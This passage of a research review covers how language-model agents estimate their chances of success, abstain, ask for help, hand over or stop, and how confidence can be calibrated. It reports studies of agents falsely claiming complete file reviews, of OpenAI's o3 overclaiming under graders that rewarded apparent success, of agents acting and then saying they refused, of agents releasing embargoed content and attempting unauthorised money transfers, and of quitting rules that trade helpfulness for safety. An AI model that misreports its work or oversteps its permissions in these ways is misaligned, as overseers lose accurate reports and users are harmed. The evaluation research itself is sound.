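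*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* manipulated confidence directly. It tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 factual questions with four options each. It mainly measured confidence by the probability a model gave its chosen option, not by the confidence the model stated. The study rescaled these probabilities to match accuracy on a separate set of questions.

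In the first phase, the models had to answer every question, so their confidence could be measured before they had the option to abstain. In the second phase, they could abstain, and GPT-4o did so on 57% of the questions. When its earlier confidence was 10 points higher, it was about 12 points less likely to abstain. Confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty or subject did.

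GPT-4o wasn't very selective about which questions it skipped. Its accuracy was 63.7% when it had to answer every question and 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer. Assuming the option to skip didn't change its answers, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it skipped. The prompt encouraged skipping by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one.

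The third phase provided the causal evidence, using Gemma on 500 questions. The researchers calculated the difference between its activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then shifted its activations on new questions along that difference. Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions without a shift, 66.5% with the strongest shift towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence.

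The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from the "abstain" option to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how Gemma turned confidence into a decision. But they defined high confidence as a large difference between the probability of the best answer and that of "abstain". Gemma always picked its most probable option, so that difference also determined whether it abstained. The push could therefore have changed Gemma's belief that it was right, or just its inclination to pick "abstain". The experiment shows that an internal state controls abstention, but is weaker evidence that this state is an estimate of success.

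In the fourth phase, the models were told to answer only if their confidence was above a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, so it could respond to an explicit rule. Wang and colleagues' models had to work out the threshold from the penalty, which may partly explain why they didn't respond to it. GPT-4o was still much more cautious than the rule required. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained about half the time even with a threshold of 46%.

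Gemma hardly responded to the prompt used for the other models, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and chose the one that made it abstain most at the highest threshold. They left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. The results therefore describe models and prompts that produce a reasonable amount of abstention, and an agent in ordinary use may abstain less readily.

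### What the stated number tracks

In the same study, the models also rated their confidence in words. These ratings helped predict abstention in all four models, even after accounting for answer probabilities, but were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) followed this up with eight models, four of them reasoning models. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence without knowing that a decision would follow. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

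Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Answer probabilities predicted both about equally well. In the four models without reasoning, Kumaran also removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with answer probabilities. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

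The decision whether to abstain seems to form early. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the activations just after the answer predicted this decision with an AUROC of 0.94, before the model had seen the prompt offering the choice. A similar probe for correctness reached only 0.66. Pushing the activations towards low stated confidence made the model abstain more, even after Kumaran removed the part of the direction shared with answer probabilities. Pushing them towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained.

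Kumaran proposes that the written number and the decision both come from the same internal state, a readiness to stand by the answer, and doesn't claim that the number causes the decision. If this also holds for estimates made before the work starts, it would change how we should interpret the close match that Barkan and colleagues found. A model inclined to take the contract would output both "85%" and "YES" without first judging its chances. Getting the model to write a lower number might then leave its choices unchanged.

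Kumaran suggests that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning might produce this pattern by rewarding signals that control caution and style without tying them to correctness, but the experiments didn't test any training stage. They also covered confidence in finished answers, not forecasts of success on long tasks. To test whether agents use their estimates when choosing tasks, researchers could ask for an estimate in one conversation and offer the same task in another, varying the payments and penalties. If the agent's choices followed its earlier estimates, and the minimum chance of success it accepted changed with the payments and penalties, that would be much stronger evidence that it decides by judging its chances.

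## Asking for help, handing over and stopping

In the contract experiment, models could only attempt a task or decline it. Agents in ordinary use can also ask a question, pass the work to a person or a stronger model, or stop partway. The harm from an overestimate depends on how good those alternatives are.

### When handing over is worth the cost

Suppose a completed task is worth V, a failed one costs L, and handing it over costs C but guarantees success. If the agent's chance of success is p, going ahead is worth pV − (1 − p)L on average, and handing over is worth V − C. Going ahead is better when

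p > 1 − C/(V + L)

In an invented example, success gains V = 20, failure loses L = 20 and handing over subtracts C = 12, so the threshold for going ahead is 1 − 12/40 = 0.7. An agent that puts its chance of success at 73% goes ahead, because it expects to gain 9.2, compared with 8 from handing over. If its true chance is 35%, going ahead is worth 7 − 13 = −6, which is 14 less than handing over. The 73% and 35% are GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate for finished patches and its actual success rate. If the helper succeeds only with probability h, the threshold becomes h − C/(V + L), or 0.6 for a helper who succeeds 90% of the time.

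As with the contracts, raising the threshold can offset a bias that is the same on every task. For a bias of 38 points, the threshold would have to rise from 70% to 108%, so the agent would hand over every task. That would be correct, because even an estimate of 100% would mean a true chance of success of only 62%, which is below the original threshold.

A higher threshold can't fix poor discrimination. Suppose an agent would complete 35% of its tasks but can't tell which ones. Its best policy is to hand over every task, for an average payoff of 8. An agent that knew which tasks it would complete could keep those and hand over the rest, for an average of 0.35 × 20 + 0.65 × 8 = 12.2. Correcting the agent's estimate of its average success rate raises the payoff from −6 to 8, but the other 4.2 points require better discrimination.

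GPT-5.2-Codex was close to this case. Kaddour and colleagues corrected its estimates for finished patches with Platt scaling, which fits a curve to convert estimates into realistic probabilities, and its calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But the correction didn't change how the estimates ranked the patches, and that ranking was barely better than chance at separating successful patches from failed ones. Without a correction, accepting every patch with an estimate of 70% or higher would have let through 72% of the failed patches across the three models.

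### Asking before the work starts

An agent that asks a question keeps the task, so the calculation changes. If asking lowers the payoff by c and the answer raises the chance of success from p to p′, asking is worthwhile when (p′ − p)(V + L) > c. With the payoffs above and c = 2, the answer must raise the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. An agent that already puts its chance at 97% can expect a gain of at most 3 percentage points, so we would expect overconfident agents to ask less.

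The answer also has to arrive in time. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, using long tasks from *LHAW* (2026) that have part of their instructions missing. They supplied the missing part at set points in the run, whether or not the agent had asked for it. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on a tool-use benchmark when the instructions left out either the goal or the source of the data.

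| Missing part | Never supplied | At 10% of the run | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Supplied from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Data source | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first tenth of the run, while information about the data source stays useful until about halfway. In their results, though, the gain from learning the data source had dropped from 13 points to 3 by the 30% mark. They also write that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none, but on software repairs, supplying a missing rule at the 90% mark still raised success from 56% to 68%. It is safer to conclude that early answers usually help much more than late ones.

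In another 300 sessions on simulated office work, the agents decided for themselves whether to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The paper calls GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", but every task had something missing, so asking in about half the sessions isn't obviously too much.

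In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can tell when they shouldn't proceed. They gave 17 models 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task was sound and the other had a single change, such as a missing detail or a contradiction, that meant the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. In 166 pairs, the problem was detectable before the agent did anything.

On average, the models passed 80.6% of the sound tasks and 59.1% of the flawed ones. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. Models did best when the flaw was a missing tool that the task required (67% of pairs) and much worse when the flaw was contradictory instructions (33%).

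Being good at the tasks hardly helped the models recognise the flawed ones. If the two abilities were unrelated, the average model would get both halves right in about 48% of pairs (0.806 × 0.591), which is close to the actual average of 45.7%. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did better on the flawed tasks (79.0%) than on the sound ones (76.5%). So a more capable agent will not necessarily ask for help more sensibly.

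### Does training make models less willing to abstain?

The agent studies tested only finished models. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared training stages, but with questions instead of agent tasks. It has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including some with false premises or missing facts. A small language model classified whether each response abstained, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

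One study compared the Llama 3.1 base model with the Tülu 3 models produced from it at each stage of tuning. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO made the models more likely to abstain on most kinds of unanswerable question. The main exception was questions whose context lacked a necessary fact, on which the models abstained much less after supervised fine-tuning. Training with rewards for correct answers then made the models abstain less overall.

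Huang and colleagues had found that the same model series made more confident errors after DPO. So preference training can make a model both more confident in its wrong answers and more willing to say that a question has no answer. The two results come from different questions and don't conflict, but they show that a model's confidence in its answers is a poor guide to whether it will abstain. The questions with missing facts are probably the closest to an agent's incomplete instructions, and supervised fine-tuning caused most of the damage on those.

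Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary tuned models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science. The reasoning often contained doubts, but the final answer was still definite. Both models had learned to reason by imitating worked solutions from another model, so this drop isn't direct evidence about the effect of rewarding correct answers.

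### Handing over midway

Some gaps in the information needed for a task become apparent only after work begins. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) used 300 software and database tasks. In each, annotators removed, contradicted or made vague three to five necessary facts. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who supplied a fact only if the question was about one of these gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 11% of the gaps when it saw only the description of a database task, and 61% when it could explore the database.

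The success rates below count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

| Tasks | Model | Solved with all facts | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that hit a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
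| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

The drop in solved tasks makes it look as if the models asked less often than they did, because a single unresolved gap was enough to fail a task. A typical task had four gaps, so an agent with an independent 80% chance of asking about each one would ask about all four only 41% of the time. The share of gaps that a model asked about is a fairer measure, and it was at most 36% on software tasks.

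Failed runs suggest that overconfidence is only part of the cause. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs and rarely noticed that anything was missing, as we would expect from overconfident agents. Claude often did notice. In 45% of its failures to follow the task's requirements, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. More accurate estimates of their chances might help the GPT models, but Claude would also need to act on its doubts.

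In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the confidence estimates that models made during the work fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. A rule that called for help whenever confidence fell would therefore interrupt good runs about as often as bad ones. These estimates could be used to trigger a handover if they fell mainly when a run was going badly.

Ordinary tests of confidence can miss this kind of problem because AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, while a handover rule depends on their size. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) propose scoring the estimate at every step against the final outcome and taking a weighted average, with more weight on early steps. Suppose an agent estimates 90%, 80% and 70% over three steps and then fails. With the Brier score and weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, its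 penalty is 0.70. If every estimate had been 50 points lower, the penalty would have been 0.12.

A companion paper, *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, rescaled agents' confidence on a benchmark of customer-service conversations. AUROC changed by a negligible 0.3 standard errors or so, while the paper's own score changed by about 43 standard errors. The paper also found that, on a simulated shopping site, counting only completed runs would discard 47% of the sample, and that the discarded runs were about three times as long as the rest. A timely handover could save the most work in those longer runs.

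Their method for including unfinished runs assumes that runs stop for reasons unrelated to how they were going, such as a fixed step limit. This assumption fails once agents hand over work because their confidence has dropped. A developer would then need to let a random sample of those runs continue to find out whether the low estimates were right.

Evidence from ordinary use is more encouraging. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, which may account for some of this.

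Anthropic acknowledges that the study couldn't check whether Claude stopped at the right moments or asked necessary questions. Claude's most common reasons for stopping were to offer a choice between approaches (35%), to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), and to clarify a vague request (13%). Requests for missing credentials and for approval came next. A low chance of success wasn't among the five reasons listed, so these results aren't evidence that Claude was acting on estimates of its own success.

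### Stopping when the work could do harm

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would abandon risky work. Twelve models went through 144 simulated scenarios involving tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The instructions were harmless but incomplete, and the simulator was set up to make mistakes likely.

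Each model worked under three prompts. The first didn't mention quitting, the second offered it as an option, and the third listed situations in which the agent had to quit, such as when it couldn't rule out negative consequences. Another language model rated safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. The table shows results for four of the models.

| Model | Safety: no mention, option, rules | Helpfulness: no mention, option, rules | Quit rate: option, rules |
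|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01, 1.46, 2.22 | 1.05, 1.06, 1.03 | 34%, 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89, 1.27, 1.87 | 1.16, 1.02, 0.85 | 30%, 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78, 1.75, 2.11 | 1.96, 1.87, 1.91 | 1%, 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45, 0.47, 0.41 | 0.78, 0.90, 0.81 | 1%, 0% |

Across all 12 models, the rules raised safety by 0.40 on average and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. But helpfulness fell by about 0.10 in the six commercial models and rose by about 0.04 in the open ones, several of which hardly ever quit. GPT-4o lost more than a quarter of its helpfulness.

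Offering the option to quit without rules raised safety by 0.17, and Bonagiri and colleagues attribute the small effect to a "compulsion to act". But Claude 4 Sonnet quit a third of the scenarios when it had only the option. GPT-5 almost never quit without the rules, yet it started out much safer than any other model, so a low quit rate doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is reckless. Since all 144 scenarios were risky, the experiment can't show how often the rules would make agents abandon safe work.

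An agent that stops too late can leave the user worse off than if it had never started. In one scenario from Liu and colleagues, the user asked the agent to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before they pointed out the problem. In 2.6% of runs on flawed tasks, the agent went ahead and then said it had refused. In another 17.8%, it held back, which did no harm, but never explained why.

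In many of these failures, the agents seem to have had the information they needed. When the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of the agents that failed to stop had already seen it in a tool's output. Models were also no more careful with tasks that would change something, such as sending an email, than with tasks that only required a report. A model following a consistent handover rule would be more cautious where failure would do more harm.

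These studies recorded whether agents asked or stopped, but not how likely the agents thought they were to succeed. Overconfidence would help explain the results, but nobody has yet shown that the most overconfident agents are the ones that fail to ask.

### False reports of finished work

An overseer can also step in after the work is done, if the agent reports what is missing. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with OverclaimBench. Twelve models reviewed collections of files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs, and had to report how much they had covered. The researchers compared each report with the record of what the agent had opened. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

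The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent misled the user in its report, either by falsely claiming a full review (52.8%) or by not mentioning the unread files (27.5%). The table gives these results as shares of all runs.

| Model | Incomplete | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
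| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All twelve | 68% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that had opened every file missed 32% of the defects, while those that falsely claimed a full review missed 58%. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (77%), but their users knew the review was incomplete.

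These rates probably overstate how often agents mislead users on everyday work. Smyth and colleagues made the file collections large and complicated partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it.

A false report is a different kind of error from a mistaken forecast. An agent that says it read 40 files when it opened 25 is contradicting its own record, whereas one that gives a repair a 90% chance of working can be well calibrated even if the repair fails. OverclaimBench involves no probabilities, so it doesn't show whether these agents were overconfident about the quality of their reviews. A program can check a claim about past actions against the log, but it takes a series of results to show whether forecasts are too high.

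If an agent falsely reports that its review covered everything, an overseer will think the review more likely to be sound and may get no warning of a problem, just as if the agent had overstated its chance of success. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the false claims it examined overstated what the agent had achieved, and it warns that a false claim of a clean check can end testing too early.

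### Other reasons for not escalating

Rewards for finishing may discourage agents from asking for help, even when they estimate their chances of success accurately. Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders may score an agent higher for claiming its work is complete than for admitting a gap. They note that OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI then trained o3 on impossible tasks and rewarded honest admissions. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled users in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, but we can't tell how much the training helped without comparing them with a version that didn't have it.

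Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B with a reward that gave 0.3 points for each question that hit a gap and took away 0.1 for each one that didn't, plus a final reward for the share of gaps it found. Counting only the rewards for individual questions, asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of hitting a gap is above 25%. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database work also improved its questions on software. The reward didn't depend on estimates of success, so agents can learn to ask without first learning to predict whether they'll succeed.

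Unclear instructions also matter, because an agent may reasonably take an order to complete a task as an order to make its own assumptions. In the quitting experiment, the same models became much safer with a prompt that specified when to stop, which suggests that they had often recognised the risk but hadn't treated it as a reason to quit.

In a team, each agent may leave a problem for the others. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to balance catching nearly every case against keeping costs down, and couldn't fully achieve both. When a single agent running on Anthropic's Mythos Preview built the program, it caught 59 percentage points more of the cases than when a manager and eight coders built it using the same model. The difference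 was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6, and on another task Mythos Preview had the smallest difference of the models tested.

Agents in teams were less likely than a single agent to check whether the whole program was safe, and more likely to ignore a problem, explain it away or leave it to others. The coders in the basic team couldn't send messages, so they had little chance to raise concerns. But neither adding a group chat nor having agents review each other's work reliably helped. The most reliable fix was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write a safety document for everyone. Since the single agent and the team used the same model, the difference is hard to explain by the model's general confidence in itself.

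### Too many questions, and questions of permission

An agent that doubts itself too much also causes problems. With the payoffs from the start of this section, an agent with a true chance of 90% gains 16 on average by going ahead. If it puts its chance at 60%, it hands over and gets only 8. Frequent questions also take up people's time, and people may start to approve requests without reading them. On the software tasks in HiL-Bench, about three-quarters of Claude's questions didn't address any of the gaps, so just getting it to ask more could mostly add interruptions.

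People who use agents a lot seem to prefer that the agent interrupt them less. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have been watching for problems instead of approving every step, which makes it more important that the agent stops at the right moments.

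A model's chance of success also doesn't show whether an action is permitted or harmful. In one test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 read out a label marking a document as confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content anyway. Correctly estimating that it could complete the task wouldn't have prevented this.

The handover rule assumes that success is good and failure is bad. When the action is harmful, V is negative, and a higher chance of success can make going ahead worse. In another test, three models tried to transfer $5,000,000 when they shouldn't have, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. An agent therefore has to check separately whether it is allowed to act and whether it can succeed.

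## Ways to correct the estimates

Lowering every estimate by the same amount can remove an agent's average overconfidence, but a correction separates successes from failures better only if it lowers the estimates more on tasks the agent fails. Calibration error (ECE) alone doesn't show which of these improvements a correction has made, so AUROC matters for every method. The methods that need the fewest resources adjust the estimate after the model gives it, and those that need the most retrain the model.

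### Rescaling estimates with past results

Platt scaling turns an estimate s into 1/(1 + exp(−(as + b))), with a and b fitted to past results. If a is positive, this keeps the estimates in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. If the estimates barely predict the results, the fitted a is close to zero, and every task gets nearly the same probability.

This is probably what happened when Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates for finished patches and got an ECE of 0.01. An estimate of 35% for every patch would have had an ECE of zero. Its Brier score would have been 0.35 × 0.65 ≈ 0.23, compared with 0.40 for the original estimates.

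They don't say whether they tested the curve on tasks they hadn't used to fit it, which matters with only 100 tasks. If we split those tasks in half at random, the two halves' success rates would differ by about 8 percentage points on average. A curve fitted to one half would usually be wrong by about that much on the other, so 0.01 is probably too optimistic for new tasks, even similar ones.

Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, did use held-out tasks. They ran three small coding models on Bash, SQL and Python tasks of up to ten turns, and rescaled the probabilities the models gave to their own tokens. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on Python, ECE was only 0.002, but AUROC was 0.52. The Brier score was 0.230, about what the model would get by always predicting its 35.6% success rate.

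### Asking a reviewer to look for faults

Kaddour and colleagues also told a reviewer to search for bugs, edge cases and gaps before giving an estimate, instead of asking it whether a patch was correct. The last two columns show how much this lowered the average estimate.

| Model | ECE, standard | ECE, fault-finding | AUROC, standard | AUROC, fault-finding | Drop on patches that passed | Drop on patches that failed |
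|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 8 points | 16 points |

For GPT-5.2-Codex, the new instructions lowered estimates about equally for patches that passed and patches that failed. Rescaling does this better and for less money. For Gemini and Opus, estimates fell more for failed patches than for passing ones, so the search for faults may have turned up real information. But neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Opus), and only 22 of Gemini's patches and 27 of Opus's had passed.

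For example, one failed patch for the Open Library website added a field to the list that the site requests from its search engine. The standard reviewer judged that this looked right and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The fault-finding reviewer found that a later function would still leave the field out of the response, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

Even with fault-finding, all three models had Brier scores worse than the 0.25 that a constant estimate of 50% would get. The reviews also cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23. Presenting the patch as the user's work might lower the estimates more cheaply, as it did for short answers.

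A method with a higher ECE is sometimes a better starting point. When Kaddour and colleagues took the higher of the estimates made before and after the work, overconfidence got worse, but AUROC rose to 0.68 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.65 for Opus, higher than for either estimate alone. A developer could use past results to rescale these estimates to reduce overconfidence while keeping the better ranking. The test covered only 100 tasks, however, so the improvement in ranking could be due to chance.

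### Predicting success from the whole run

Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC) predicts an agent's success from the token probabilities and length of its run, instead of from the agent's stated estimate. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) recorded the probability of every token an agent wrote and summarised each run in 48 numbers. These describe how confidence changed from step to step, how much it fluctuated within a step, what it was at the start and end, and how long the run was. A logistic regression learned from past runs how to weight these numbers to predict success.

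The table compares the agents' stated confidence with a version of HTC that drops the less useful numbers.

| Test | ECE, stated | ECE, HTC | AUROC, stated | AUROC, HTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple factual questions | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

HTC ranked runs better on the first two tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, where ECE fell the most, it mainly learned that the agent was usually wrong. Judging by the other scores, the agent probably got about 10% of these questions right. If so, estimating 10% for every question would have given a Brier score of about 0.09, the same as HTC's.

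The comparison with simpler corrections on that test favours HTC because Zhang and colleagues used temperature scaling, which left an ECE of about 0.44. In its usual form, temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every estimate by the same number, so it can lower a 90% estimate towards 50% but never below it. Platt scaling doesn't have this limit and would probably have removed most of the error.

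Zhang and colleagues also applied HTC to tests it hadn't been trained on. A version trained on simple factual questions worked as well on HotpotQA as one trained on HotpotQA itself. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a version trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, had an ECE of 0.50, compared with 0.03 for one trained on Humanity's Last Exam itself. AUROC was nearly the same (0.65 and 0.64), so the warning signs still distinguished successes from failures about as well. The ECE was higher because the average success rate HTC had learned from MMLU-Pro was far too high for Humanity's Last Exam.

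Training on seven sets of questions helped with GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks for AI assistants. The resulting version had an ECE of 0.12 on GAIA without any GAIA results in its training data, compared with 0.14 for a version trained on GAIA. The GAIA-trained version had a better AUROC (0.69 against 0.65) and Brier score.

Most of these tests end in a short answer. Mammen and colleagues used coding tasks, which are closer to agents' work, to compare HTC with a probe on the model's activations at the end of each action. The figures below are averages over their three models and three kinds of task.

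| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled token probability | 0.036 | 0.220 | 0.55 |
| HTC | 0.055 | 0.200 | 0.70 |
| Probe on activations | 0.042 | 0.179 | 0.76 |

Rescaled token probability has the lowest ECE but is the least useful for choosing which runs to check. The probe ranked runs better than HTC in eight of the nine combinations, but it requires access to the model's internal activations, which users of commercial models rarely have. The probe and HTC both need the whole run, so in this form they can help users decide whether to accept finished work but can't prevent wasted effort.

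### Rewarding accurate confidence

Retraining can change the estimate that the model itself gives. Damani and colleagues called their method RLCR, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier penalty.

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of q. The average penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p, so the model minimizes its average penalty by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 40%, stating 90% adds 0.25 to the average penalty.

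If the penalty were used alone, a model could avoid it by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. With the correctness reward included, the average total is p² − (q − p)², where p is the probability that the answer is correct and q is the stated confidence. A model that honestly states q = p earns p² on average, so it should choose the answer most likely to be right.

Not every scoring rule has this property. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier penalty, a model that had a 50% chance of being right and reported it honestly would earn 0.5 + ln 0.5 ≈ −0.19 on average. It would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which would earn 0.

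Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with training on correctness alone, starting from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training data | Test questions | ECE, correctness only | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, correctness only | AUROC, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Three mathematics sets | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
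| Mathematics | Five other sets | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

RLCR improved both measures on familiar and unfamiliar questions, and accuracy never fell by more than 2 points. But its errors on unfamiliar questions, 0.21 and 0.25, are still large. On mathematics, a separate classifier trained to judge the answers ranked them better than RLCR did (0.78 against 0.67), though it did worse on other subjects.

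RLCR also has the model analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, but most of the benefit came from the reward. Giving the same instructions to the model trained on correctness alone lowered ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 without writing the analysis.

Preference training can also teach accurate confidence. *LoVEC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used DPO on pairs of responses with identical sentences but different confidence scores. The preferred response had scores from a fact-checker, and the rejected one had random wrong scores. The resulting models were better calibrated on long answers. These pairs directly reward accurate scores, while Leng and colleagues' corrected reward model and Huang and colleagues' limits on DPO's margins reduce a pressure towards overconfidence.

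### When calibration improves but ranking gets worse

Rewarding a model for accurate confidence doesn't always help it tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with three such methods. During training, ECE, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.24–0.26 to 0.08–0.14. But AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68.

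They trace this to the narrow range of confidence scores that the model gives before training. Fewer than 5% of its responses had a confidence below 50%, even though many of its responses were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward scores that the model produces, so the model learns little about the ones it rarely tries.

Suppose the true chance of success is 40%, and the model says 95% in 98% of its responses and 40% in the rest. Saying 40% earns a higher Brier reward on average, but the push towards it is weak because the model rarely gives that answer. If the model gave the two answers equally often, the push would be about 13 times as strong.

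Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. For each question, they sampled 50 responses and gave each one a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, right answers have a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%, so the average across responses is still 60%. They then chose equal numbers of examples for every target that occurred, from 0% to 100%, which taught the model to use the whole scale. The model learned confidence from all these responses but learned reasoning only from the correct ones.

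The table shows averages over eight mathematics tests and eight tests of other subjects. DCPO and C3RL are two other methods that reward accurate confidence.

| Version | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| RLCR | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
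| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| DCPO | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| C3RL | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

These results don't fully fit the account of falling AUROC, because RLCR and DCPO both ranked answers better than the starting model did. One possible reason is that their training discarded questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. If the training curves came from the remaining questions, they would miss any improvement in telling easy questions from hard ones. The table does show the trade-off for C3RL, which lowered both ECE and AUROC on mathematics, and for CalibSFT alone, which did the same on other subjects.

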